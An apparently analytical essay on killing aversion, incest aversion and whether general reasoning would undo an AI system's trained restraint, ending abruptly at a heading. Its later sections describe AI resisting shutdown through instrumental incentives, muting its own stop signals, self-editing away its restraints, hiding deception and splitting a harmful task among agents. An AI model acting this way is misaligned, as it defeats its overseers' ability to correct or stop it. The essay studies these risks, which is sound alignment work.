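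Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, used these figures in *On Killing* (1995) to argue that most people have a powerful resistance to killing and that the army overcame it by making target practice more realistic. Sheepdog Tip of the Day's *Before Combat tip 122* reproduces his description of the method. A soldier stands in a foxhole in full equipment while man-shaped targets pop up briefly in front of him. If he hits a target, it drops at once, and enough hits earn him a badge, which may bring praise or a three-day pass. Grossman compares this to how psychologists train animals with rewards.

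American Heritage (1989) recounts that the historian Roger Spiller couldn't find any data behind Marshall's figures, which would be striking evidence that training can defeat a reluctance to kill if they were right. Marshall said in his book that he had interviewed about 400 rifle companies, but he said 603 in lectures and later "something over 500". His assistant, who was usually at the interviews in Europe, couldn't remember him ever asking who had fired. Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no tallies. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

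Marshall did interview soldiers thoroughly after the battle for Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943. The army's history of that battle, which drew on his manuscript, describes soldiers firing too much rather than too little. Once, a man shouted that there were Japanese soldiers in the trees, and American troops fired wildly at the bushes and would not stop when ordered.

For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, an officer who escorted Marshall to several group interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered that Marshall raised the subject of firing only in passing and took few notes. Chambers thinks Marshall's original figure was probably a guess.

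Even an accurate count of the men who fired would not have shown that soldiers were reluctant to kill. *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011) lists other reasons for a rifleman to hold his fire. He may see no target, have orders to wait or want to avoid giving away his position. Marshall also asked each company about a single action, so he couldn't have known whether the same men held back every time. Canadian officers who filled in questionnaires after combat complained about too much shooting and never about too little. British and Canadian weapons specialists studied more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe and do not seem to have noticed any sign that most of the men weren't firing. Engen does mention some American reports, independent of Marshall, that treated failure to fire as a problem.

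Better evidence comes from Vietnam. In 1987, Russell Glenn surveyed 258 veterans of the US 1st Cavalry Division, and he summarises the results on HistoryNet. Only nine said they had never fired at the enemy. People may not admit to this, so Glenn also asked about their comrades. The veterans estimated that about 84% of the men with rifles and other individual weapons fired in a typical engagement. Many of the rest had other jobs, such as treating the wounded or calling in artillery. Others had no clear shot, a jammed rifle or an attack of fear that usually passed. Personal beliefs about killing played only a small part.

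There is no trustworthy figure for how many soldiers fired in the Second World War, so nobody can say whether realistic drill raised the firing rate, or by how much. The drill may still work, perhaps by making soldiers faster and steadier under fire. Soldiers may also feel reluctant to kill but fire anyway, which a count of who fired would miss. But the claim that most people cannot bring themselves to kill in battle has very little support.

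Some soldiers are troubled after they kill. *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* (2005) accepts that armies should train soldiers to kill by reflex, but warns that the soldiers will probably reconsider the act later and may suffer great guilt if they can't justify it. This guilt comes from thinking about what they have done, unlike extinguished fear, which can return when the surroundings change. Reflection therefore sometimes works against the training, and the article recommends that officers explain to their soldiers beforehand why the killing is justified.

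### Switches, bombs and drones

Philosophers and psychologists use the trolley problem, a thought experiment, to study when people will accept one death to prevent several. In one version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Fewer people are willing to push the man than to flip the switch (*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*). Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to such dilemmas and found the same overall pattern in every country, though its strength varied.

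Besides being closer to the victim, the bystander on the bridge has to use physical force and uses the man's body to stop the trolley. Joshua Greene and colleagues varied these features separately in 2009. About a third of people approved of pushing the man, whether by hand or with a pole. About three in five approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch, and it made little difference whether the switch was beside him or far away. Using physical force seems to matter more than being near the victim, which fits the idea that people are averse to the form of the act.

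Those are judgements about imaginary cases, whereas Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s measured behaviour, though some participants may have doubted that the victim was real. An experimenter told people to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. When the man was in another room, 26 of 40 people went up to the maximum, compared with 12 of 40 when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate.

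Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, tested the effect of distance while keeping the physical action nearly the same. They asked students to try out a machine that seemed to crush ladybirds but only made a noise. Some students sat next to the machine, and others operated it over a video link from another room. Each had to kill at least two insects and could kill up to ten. Among the 205 who believed the story, the remote students felt less bad about it (5.1 on a 9-point scale, against 5.9). They also killed slightly more insects, an average of about 7.0 against 6.4, but this difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment with the same machine had found a clear difference in the number of insects killed but not in how students felt.

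Killing at a distance in war often spares the killer both hands-on violence and the sight of the victim. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates and may never learn whom they hit. Bomber crews usually see little more, but the American aircraft that burned much of Tokyo in March 1945 flew low enough for some of their crews to smell burning flesh.

Drone crews are much further away than that but see much more. They may watch a person for days, launch the missile and study the damage on a screen. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, describe a study of US Army drone operators in which 8.2% developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) within two years. They give the usual range for deployed combat troops as 10 to 18%. The lower rate may mean that distance protects people, but operators may also hide their symptoms, and the diagnostic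 criteria for PTSD centre on direct exposure to danger. Crews who carry out strikes report more guilt and shame than crews who only watch.

Some groups of drone operators are not badly affected. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, studied 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had seen battlefield scenes on their screens. The operators' average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the levels that suggest a disorder. When operators do suffer, long shifts and lost sleep may be partly responsible.

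Pressing a button doesn't look or feel like violence, so killing at a distance probably doesn't trigger the aversion to violent acts. Distance probably only delays concern for the victim, which can still arise once the operator sees the result or thinks about it. A gunner who never finds out what the shell hit may feel neither. The studies of drone crews are consistent with this account but don't test it, since they didn't track what operators felt at each stage.

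### Dividing the work of killing

Organisations can create this kind of distance on purpose. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 men that shot some 1,500 Jews at Józefów in Poland in July 1942. Their commander offered to excuse men who felt unable to take part, and only about a dozen accepted at first. The rest overrode whatever reluctance they felt, although many were badly shaken afterwards. In later operations, the battalion mostly cleared ghettos and forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, while auxiliaries from elsewhere did much of the shooting. Browning argues that this division of labour made it easier for the policemen to take part in mass murder.

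When Utah executed Ronnie Lee Gardner by firing squad in 2010, one of the five rifles held a blank, so that each marksman could think he might not have fired a fatal shot. Responsibility can also be divided in a modern air strike, where one person may identify the target, another approve it and a third release the weapon. Braun (2026), in *Moral injury in modern warfare*, argues that dividing responsibility this way changes how people experience their part in a killing but doesn't create the moral distress.

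Measuring success by numbers can also weaken reluctance to kill. *The logic of body counting* (2025) argues that armies began counting enemy dead to judge progress in wars with vague goals, but that the counts came to encourage killing and dehumanise the enemy. An officer who reports a total doesn't have to picture anyone dying. Similarly, someone could split a harmful task among several AI agents so that no agent's step resembles anything it learned to avoid.

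### Laws of war and conscientious objection

The laws of war cover people who may never feel any revulsion at killing, including officers who plan attacks from a desk and leave the violence to others. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets that can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military gain. It places duties on both the people who plan an attack and those who carry it out. Commanders are also responsible for crimes that they knew their troops were committing and did nothing to stop.

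The law adopts the original reaction but doesn't copy it exactly. It lets a soldier bayonet an enemy who is still fighting, which most people would find horrifying, but forbids shooting one who has surrendered. Most countries have also joined a 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, although the act of burying a mine isn't violent.

Armies have reasons for such limits besides revulsion. They want the enemy to spare their captured soldiers, and commanders want troops who obey orders. *War without limits* (2025), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that the idea of unlimited war is a historical anomaly, which would mean that restraint is much older than modern treaties.

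Rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force, are often stricter than the law. In Vietnam, American units sometimes entered zones where they were not allowed to fire. Such an order applies whether or not the soldier feels reluctant, and it can restrain someone who is angry or frightened.

Conscientious objectors adopt a limit for themselves. A veteran quoted on HistoryNet remembered a medic who refused to carry a weapon. Asked whether he would fire if the platoon was about to be overrun and his friends might die, the medic said no. Other objectors wouldn't shoot anyone themselves but helped others do it by carrying ammunition for machine guns, so their limit applied to their own conduct rather than to whether people died.

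When people adopt a limit by reasoning, further reasoning can lead them to abandon it. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. Their governments knew that mines harm civilians but decided that defending their territory mattered more.

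## Sexual aversion between people raised together

The rule against sex between close relatives has lasted much better than the landmine treaty, which several governments left once staying in it seemed too great a disadvantage. People have even extended the rule to situations their ancestors never faced. It is the main human case of an instinctive limit that planning and culture have mostly preserved.

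The limit protects the health of children. Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that do little damage as long as the second copy of the gene works. Close relatives often carry the same variants, so their children are more likely to inherit two faulty copies of the same gene. People can't see each other's genes, so an instinct against inbreeding has to rely on some other sign of kinship.

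In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other, whether or not they are related. Sigmund Freud thought that people's first sexual wishes are for members of their own family, and that the incest taboo exists to restrain those wishes. Ordinary siblings can't settle the question because they grow up with both the closeness and the taboo, so researchers looked for unrelated children who had grown up like siblings.

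### Kibbutz marriages and Taiwanese brides

Until the 1980s, most children in the kibbutzim, Israel's communal villages, ate, studied and slept in a house with others their own age and saw their parents for a few hours each afternoon. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, describe how the anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way. Only 14 couples, or 0.5%, came from the same peer group, whereas Shepher calculated an expected rate of about 4% in small groups. None of the 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* points out that 12 of them had shared a group only after the age of three, so the first three years may matter most.

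Marriage records are a poor measure of attraction, though. Most of these young people served in the army before they married and met many possible partners there. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) describes a reanalysis by John Hartung, which found that the number of marriages within peer groups was close to what chance would produce, given how many other partners were available.

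The evidence from Taiwan is stronger. Until the mid-twentieth century, many families there adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her to marry their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf, in *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, calls these unions *minor marriages*. In a *major marriage*, the bride and groom usually first met on their wedding day. Wolf used household registers to reconstruct more than 20,000 marriages of both kinds. Women who had joined their future husband's family young had a fertility rate 40% lower than that of women in major marriages, and were three times as likely to divorce.

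Births were also more frequent among wives who had arrived at a later age. Wives who had arrived before their first birthday had about 185 births per 1,000 years of marriage, compared with 229 for those who had arrived at three and 265 for those who had arrived at ten.

Parents had practical reasons to arrange these marriages. Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion* quotes a woman who explained that adopting daughters-in-law saved her money and trouble, because a grown son's wedding required expensive feasts and a payment to the bride's family. The parents' planning therefore worked against the aversion, but their children had to live with the result.

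Critics have suggested other reasons why minor marriages went badly. These marriages had low status, and many families treated the adopted girl harshly, which may have made her resent the son. Low status can't explain why fertility rose with the girl's age at adoption, because all the marriages in that comparison were minor ones. Harsh treatment might explain it, since a girl who arrived earlier would have endured more of it.

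About 5% of the wives in minor marriages provide a partial test, because they joined the family before their husband was born. They were usually small children at his birth. Their fertility rate was 193, almost as low as the 180 that Wolf found when the wife was the baby and the husband a small child. If harsh treatment were the cause, the rate should have risen with the wife's age at adoption, but it showed no clear rise. However, the numbers are small and irregular.

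Shor describes another objection, that the couple grew up as brother and sister and learned only around the time of the wedding that they were not. Marrying would then have meant breaking the taboo as they understood it. Science News, however, reports that the family considered the girl a daughter-in-law from the day she arrived.

Minor marriages still produced more than four children on average. Growing up together seems to have made these couples less attracted to each other without stopping them from having sex.

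### How the mind might estimate kinship

If childhood closeness produces the aversion, the mind must keep track of that closeness. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the mind estimates how closely related each familiar person is and uses that estimate to regulate both generosity and sexual aversion. They tested this by asking more than 600 people how much they helped a particular sibling, how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other siblings was.

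The answers suggested that people use two cues to recognize siblings. An older child may see their mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child can't have seen this and has to rely on weaker evidence, such as how long the two have lived in the same home. Among people judging an older sibling, more years together went with more help, more disgust and stronger moral opposition to incest. Among people who had seen their mother care for a younger sibling as a baby, help and aversion were high however long the two had lived together.

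People's beliefs about whether they were related mattered much less. Even when people thought a sibling was adopted or a stepsibling, the years they had lived together still predicted how much they helped that sibling and how averse they were to the idea of sex with them. Knowing that a brother is adopted doesn't seem to remove the aversion, much as knowing that a glass floor is safe doesn't always remove the fear of falling.

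These are correlations, and not every study has found them. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, time spent living with a sibling of the other sex did not have the expected effect, although the sample was small.

### Attraction among kibbutz peers

Shepher had inferred people's feelings from their marriages, so Shor and Simchai asked people directly. They interviewed 60 adults who had spent at least their first six years in a kibbutz peer group. A third reported strong attraction to at least one peer, and another fifth reported moderate attraction. Most of the others described themselves as indifferent, and only two, both women, reported aversion.

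This is a serious problem for the claim that growing up together produces disgust, but less of one for the claim that it reduces attraction. The average interviewee had about six peers of the other sex, and attraction to any one of them counted. The study also didn't compare these feelings with how the same people felt about outsiders. Some interviewees said they had been less attracted to their peers than to other people, but others said there was no difference.

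Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people who had grown up on kibbutzim and found that the men were, on average, mildly averse to their female peers. On a scale from −10 (strong aversion) to 10 (strong attraction), the men's average scores in the two samples were −2.05 and −1.39. Men were less attracted to the peers they had lived with for longer, as Westermarck would predict, but women were more attracted to the peers they had lived with for longer.

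Lieberman and Lobel's participants also judged sex between a brother and sister far more harshly than sex between kibbutz classmates. Shor argues that this shows the power of the taboo, because as children the participants had spent more time with their classmates than with their siblings. Seeing their mother care for a newborn sibling could explain some of the difference, but older siblings would seldom have seen this because kibbutz babies lived in a children's house.

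Westermarck's hypothesis probably holds only in a weaker form, in which growing up together from infancy reduces sexual attraction on average. On that reading, the incest taboo restrains people whose own feelings would not have stopped them.

### Julie and Mark

Someone who knows that the aversion protects children from inbreeding can largely avoid that danger by using contraception. In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues interviewed students about a story in which two siblings do this. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

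At first, only 20% of the students said this was acceptable. When the others gave reasons, such as birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. By the end, 32% found it acceptable. Many of the rest ran out of reasons but still said it was wrong, which Haidt called *moral dumbfounding*. He concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the judgement and that people look for reasons only afterwards. If he is right, the aversion resembles a trained reluctance, because it persists even when the person knows its original purpose doesn't apply.

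Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, offer the simpler explanation that people don't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The students gave an average of 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 to the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

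They then repeated Haidt's interview with 28 other students. Of the 21 who disapproved, none changed their mind, and 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Those 15 seemed dumbfounded, but all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the interviewers asked about the inconsistency, most students said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

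People can also object to a risk that happened not to cause harm, as they do when a drunk driver gets home safely. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, found that people who thought harm had been more likely also judged such acts more wrong. But in one of their samples, judgements about a version of the story with first cousins correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61). Royzman and colleagues have shown that many apparently dumbfounded people do have reasons, but disgust may still play a part.

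On either account, most people still objected when the genetic danger was removed. If Haidt is right, the feeling persists without a reason. If Royzman and colleagues are right, people want to protect family relationships as well as children's health, so they have adopted the limit for a broader purpose than the one that probably explains why it evolved. However, both sets of interviews concern other people's behaviour, and it is easy to condemn something one has no wish to do.

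### Relatives who never met

Siblings who grew up apart don't have the childhood closeness that would make them sexually averse to each other. Patrick Stübing, a German man who had grown up in care and with an adoptive family, met his biological sister in 2000, when he was in his twenties. They had four children, and he went to prison for incest. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the incest law in 2008, citing damage to families as well as the genetic risk. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2012 that the conviction had not violated his rights.

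The German law applies to biological siblings even if they have never lived together, but not to adoptive siblings, who may well feel the aversion. It therefore follows biological kinship more closely than the instinct does. France doesn't punish sex between consenting adult siblings, and in 2014 a majority of the German Ethics Council recommended that Germany stop punishing it.

Fertility medicine has made such meetings more likely, because one sperm donor can have dozens of children who live near each other without knowing that they are related. In the United Kingdom, clinics may use one donor's sperm or eggs to create at most ten families. The regulator also keeps a register that can warn people of a kinship their bodies can't detect. From the age of 16, a person conceived with donated sperm or eggs can ask whether they are related to someone they plan to marry or have a sexual relationship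 with, provided that the other person agrees.

The ten-family limit applies only within the country, and sperm banks can send the same donor's sperm elsewhere. In 2025 journalists reported that one donor had fathered at least 197 children across Europe while unknowingly carrying a gene variant that greatly increases the risk of cancer. Cases like this are another reason to limit donations, so donor limits are not purely an extension of the incest taboo.

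### Why the limit lasted

The limit may have lasted because people came to value it. They wanted healthy children and families without sexual rivalry, and their planning served those aims. Another possible explanation is that breaking the limit offers most people very little. A hungry person has to eat and a tired driver may lose money by stopping, but almost anyone who wants a sexual partner can look outside the family. If the limit lasted because temptation was low, it is weak evidence about an AI system whose restraint keeps it from finishing a task.

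The kibbutz interviews give some support to both. Of the 32 people who had felt attracted to a peer, only three reported full, consensual sex with someone from their group. When Shor and Simchai asked why they had held back, 15 of the 32 said they hadn't wanted to harm the group and 14 said they had other options. People could give more than one reason.

The limit also seems to fail when people have something to gain. Census returns from Roman Egypt record roughly one marriage in six as between brother and sister. Some historians think families arranged these marriages to keep their property together, while others suspect that many of the husbands were adopted sons. The limit does not reliably protect children today either. According to *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, siblings commit sexual abuse within families more often than fathers or stepfathers do, and researchers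 still know little about why.

The best test would be to study couples who learn that they are half-siblings only after falling in love. They have no childhood aversion to each other and would lose a great deal by separating. If most of them separated even when they had no plans for children and faced no pressure from the law or their families, that would suggest that they valued the limit itself. If most stayed together, low temptation would look like the better explanation of why everyone else observes the limit. The known cases come mainly from courts and newspapers, which rarely hear about couples who part quietly, so researchers would need to follow everyone who makes such a discovery.

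Another test would be to offer people a harmless way to remove the aversion. People who merely have no use for incest should not mind losing the aversion, whereas people who value it as a limit should refuse, even if offered money.

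## Would general reasoning undo an AI's trained restraint?

An AI system might one day be able to remove one of its own aversions, because software is easier to edit than a brain. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that AI systems can't yet rework themselves at will, any more than people can, but that this will change as the systems get smarter. They expect that once a system can edit itself, it will fix whatever it regards as a flaw, which might include its training to accept shutdown.

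Soares thinks restraint could fail even without self-editing. In his 2022 argument, the system only has to become good at reasoning in general.

### Soares's argument

A system that checks its assumptions and predicts consequences accurately will do better at tasks as different as writing software, playing strategy games and planning experiments. Soares compares these shared lessons to arithmetic, whose rules are the same whatever one is counting. Training on many tasks therefore keeps pushing a system toward the same general skill, which also works on problems that weren't in its training. Humans, for example, reached the moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering.

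Soares thinks goals are different from beliefs, because good reasoning is useful for almost any goal. Someone who believes a weak bridge is strong will find out when it collapses, but nothing comparable corrects a system that reasons well in pursuit of something its developers didn't intend. He calls the goal a "free parameter", meaning that the pressure toward good reasoning doesn't determine it.

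Some intermediate steps also help with almost any goal. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has an *instrumental incentive* to stay on, as a means to finishing the task. If its developers have trained it to accept shutdown, that reflex conflicts with this incentive. Soares expects the incentive to override the reflex unless researchers find a technical solution. He expects the same of training for low impact, which teaches a system to avoid large side effects.

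He illustrates the argument with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains a system to let certain characters remove it from video games, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to give good answers to moral questions. The training works, and the company concludes that the problem was easy. Then the system's abilities extend far beyond its training, but its good behaviour does not. Soares calls this the *sharp left turn*. OpenMind had also trained the system not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely. That training still holds in new situations because accuracy is useful everywhere, but the training to let people remove it fails.

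If Soares is right, good behaviour before the sharp left turn is weak evidence about behaviour after it. He notes that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this wouldn't make a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence any more likely to give up its hunger and eat purely to spread its genes. He admits that most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late.

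If good reasoning doesn't determine a system's goals, it doesn't push the system away from restraint that is already one of them. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on training having produced a reflexive reluctance rather than a goal of restraint. He supports that premise mainly with an analogy to evolution, which his critics dispute.

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Soares gave another reason to distrust reflexes. A learned aversion is triggered by the forms an act took in training, but general reasoning produces other forms, and some will have the same result without triggering the aversion. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to escape its training. As long as the act would serve the system's aims, each new way of looking at a problem is another chance to arrive at it. Developers can't simply penalise new ways of looking at problems, because a system that avoided them would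 be much less useful. The human aversion to violent-looking acts seems to have the same limitation.

Soares suggests that developers could either build a system whose aims the harmful act really wouldn't serve, or understand the system's thinking well enough to notice when it was heading toward the act. A reader of the post suggested a third option, giving the system an aversion that also covers attempts to get the same result by other means. Such a system wouldn't look for loopholes, though the reader conceded that it might still find one by accident.

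### Why people keep some instincts

Soares also points out that people don't want to lose all their instincts. They invented condoms, but they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Clever people are eager for more accurate beliefs, but they don't want a brain that makes them eat only when eating would help spread their genes. If people still love food after reflecting on it, it isn't obvious why reflection should remove an AI system's willingness to let people shut it down.

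People sometimes weaken drives and keep or strengthen limits. Users of appetite drugs reduce their hunger and increase their feeling of fullness, and most people have kept their aversion to sex with close relatives. This counts against the view that people keep drives because they want to enjoy things like food, and discard reflexes against actions because those only get in the way of what they want.

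Yudkowsky and Soares offer a better answer in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*. They argue that people use their present preferences to decide what they would like to become. Most would rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics, even though the clinics would spread more of their genes. Natural selection did not make people care about their genes above everything else, nor did it make them want to. The users of appetite drugs likewise changed their appetites because they already wanted to weigh less.

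An AI system would judge itself in the same way. Suppose it wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. It would try to fix a tendency to make bad predictions, because bad predictions would interfere with baking cheesecakes, as they would with any other goal. But it would have no reason to change its desire for cheesecakes, since that desire leads to more of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think curiosity might fare worse than the cheesecakes. Curiosity prompts an agent to explore when new information is likely to be worth having. A system that could estimate the value of information directly might conclude, correctly, that it no longer needed curiosity. People value curiosity for its own sake, but an AI system might not. They also warn that even if engineers gave a system some humane goals, this progress "might be undone in an afternoon" once the system reflected and decided that it preferred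 other goals.

But an agent that loses an impulse can still pursue what the impulse was for. The system without curiosity, for example, would still gather information. A limit is therefore likely to survive reflection if the agent values either the feeling behind it, as people value the taste of food, or what the feeling protects. In the second case, the agent may replace the feeling with a calculation, which has its own risks, as the case of the fearless patient S.M. suggests.

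### The price of muting a signal

A small calculation shows how much depends on what the agent values. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to continuing an activity, −12 to the unpleasantness of the stop signal, −1 to muting the signal, and 0 to stopping.

| What the agent minds | Stop | Continue with the signal on | Mute the signal and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the signal | 0 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
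| The signal and a real loss of 12 | 0 | 10 − 12 − 12 = −14 | 10 − 1 − 12 = −3 |
| The signal and a real loss of 2 | 0 | 10 − 12 − 2 = −4 | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |

An agent that cares only about the warning signal mutes it and gains 9. If the agent also cares about a real loss of 12, it stops, because it could mute the signal just as easily but would still suffer the loss, which is larger than the gain. If the real loss is only 2, the signal exaggerates the danger, and muting it is the right choice because the agent still gains 7. Similarly, a doctor can often safely suppress a cough.

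Greater ability can make muting easier. If the effort of muting took 15 off the payoff, the agent that minds only the signal would get −5 from muting it, so it would stop, just like the agent that minds the loss of 12. An observer couldn't tell the two apart until the effort took off less than 10. This is a small version of Soares's sharp left turn. The restraint looks secure and then fails, although the agent's values haven't changed.

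An agent may also be unsure which loss it faces. If it assigns probability *p* to a loss of 12 and the remaining probability to a loss of 2, then muting and continuing is worth 7 − 10*p* on average, so it should stop if *p* is above 0.7. Swimmers who over-breathe without having heard of blackouts are in effect setting *p* too low.

Even an agent that minds the loss will sometimes accept it. If the agent became skilled enough that continuing was worth 20, muting would bring it 20 − 1 − 12 = 7 even with the larger loss, so it would go ahead. That may be reasonable for a person who bears the loss themselves, but it is worse in an assistant that sacrifices a user's files to get a better result.

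### Can an aversion become a wish?

Readers of *Deep Deceptiveness* debated in the comments whether training could make a system care about what its aversions protect. Steven Byrnes objected that the AI system Soares had imagined was bound to fail because it wanted to complete a technical task but did not want to be helpful and honest, so it applied its intelligence only to the task. He argued that if it had also wanted to be helpful and honest, on reflection and about as strongly, it would have used the same intelligence to search its own plans for anything that might mislead its supervisors.

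Byrnes didn't claim to know how to produce such a wish. He used ice cream to show how hard it is to predict what a reward will lead to. Most people find ice cream rewarding, but some embrace their love of it while others see it as an urge they struggle to control.

Another commenter asked for a concrete example of punishment leading to a wish that the system endorses, and Byrnes gave the example of a hot stove. Someone touches a stove and burns their hand, so the thought of touching it becomes unpleasant. Wanting to touch the stove makes touching it more likely, so the thought of *wanting* to touch it becomes unpleasant too, and the thought of not wanting to touch it becomes attractive. The person now wishes not to want to touch the stove, and this wish supports the aversion.

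The other commenter replied that touching a stove is one simple act, whereas deception takes many forms. Training would probably punish a few crude signs of deception, leaving the system with a set of flinches. The system would have to work out what these had in common before it could turn them into a wish not to deceive. The commenter expected it to treat them as obstacles to its task rather than as information about what to value.

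Byrnes saw no reason why an AI's desire to complete a task would necessarily override its desire to avoid deception. Each makes the other harder to satisfy, and the outcome might depend on which desire was stronger or came first. His opponent thought the task had an advantage because it is a concrete target, while a ban on deception covers a vast range of behaviour that is hard to define. A third commenter pointed out that AI systems have learned to write poetry, which is also hard to define. Byrnes's opponent answered that a slightly wrong idea of poetry is harmless, whereas a slightly wrong idea of deception could become dangerous as the system grew more capable.

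Byrnes then suggested that rewards may be more likely than punishments to produce wishes that a system endorses. If deception is unpleasant to think about, then checking whether a plan is deceptive is unpleasant too, and a system may avoid the check. For the same reason, people often fail to look for flaws in their own plans. Punishing deception also punishes getting caught, so a system may learn to hide deception rather than avoid it. Rewarding a system for acting well might work better.

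People can also come to value a habit for its own sake just by repeating it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who has driven the same route to the grocery store a hundred times and misses the drive after moving to another city. They use the example to show that human goals are messy, and they expect AI systems to be messy in different ways. But if an AI system could come to value its habits like this, a trained reluctance might become one of its goals.

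The hot stove is an easy case because people seldom have anything to gain by touching one. Skydivers and racing cyclists have goals that their stop signals interfere with, and many of them treat the signals as obstacles, as Byrnes's opponent would predict. The medic in Vietnam who refused to carry a weapon is better evidence for Byrnes's view, because he endorsed a limit that could have had serious consequences for him, although he did so only in answer to a hypothetical question.

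### Dividing effort between two aims

Byrnes also gave a short mathematical argument that a task doesn't have to crowd out restraint. He considered an agent that wants two things and adds together the logarithms of how much it has of each. Such an agent will probably divide its effort between them. To put numbers on this, suppose that the agent spends a share *a* of its effort on its task and the rest, 1 − *a*, on restraint, such as checking its plans for harm. It gives the task nine times as much weight and tries to make this sum as large as possible:

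9 ln(*a*) + 1 ln(1 − *a*)

At the best split, moving a little more effort to the task gains as much as it loses. If *a* is the task's share of the effort, the rate of gain is 9/*a* and the rate of loss is 1/(1 − *a*). Setting them equal gives 9(1 − *a*) = *a*, so *a* = 0.9 and restraint gets a tenth of the effort. Cutting restraint's share to a hundredth would lower the sum from about −3.25 to −4.70, because the logarithm of that share falls without limit as the share approaches zero.

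Greater ability doesn't change the split. If the agent became a thousand times as productive at its task, the first term would become 9 ln(1,000*a*) = 9 ln(1,000) + 9 ln(*a*). The added amount doesn't depend on *a*, so 0.9 is still the best choice. The agent also has no reason to delete its concern for restraint, because it would judge that change by its present preferences, and by those preferences nothing could be worse than a future self that put no effort into restraint.

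The result is different if the agent adds the two quantities. The sum 9*a* + 1(1 − *a*) equals 1 + 8*a*, which is largest when *a* = 1, so the agent allocates nothing to restraint. Getting better at the task only strengthens the agent's preference for it. The agent in the table also added gains and losses, which is why it gave way when continuing became worth 20.

The logarithmic agent proves that a stable balance is possible, so general reasoning doesn't have to destroy restraint. But the agent is invented, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would produce one like it. It also matters what the second term measures. If it measures how quiet the agent's alarm is, the agent will put a tenth of its effort into keeping the alarm quiet, which it could do by muting it. And an agent that always puts some effort into restraint may still do something its developers wanted to rule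 out completely.

### Weakness of will

When Soares predicts that incentives will defeat reflexes, he assumes that the planning part of the system controls its behavior, which is often not the case in people. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, suggests that it may not be the case in future AI systems either. Training might first give a system quick, instinct-like tricks for doing a task, and only later a planner. The system would mostly rely on the instincts at first, because the planner would be worse at most things. It would use the planner more as the planner improved, but the instincts might still control its behavior in some situations. Alexander thinks that we will probably get single-minded AI systems eventually, but that weak-willed ones might come first.

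In a reply on the page *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah similarly expects AI systems to roughly fit a "bag of heuristics" model until they are significantly past human level. Such a system has mixed motives, as a person does, and mostly repeats strategies that have worked before without much understanding of why. If he is right, a trained reluctance might last longer than Soares's argument suggests.

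Weakness of will doesn't always favour caution. An instinct to refrain could defeat a harmful plan, but an instinct to finish the job could also defeat a plan to be careful, just as a craving can defeat a diet. Alexander's order of events, in which instinct comes before planning, also may not apply if developers add the reluctance late in training, when the system can already plan.

### Protecting restraint from change

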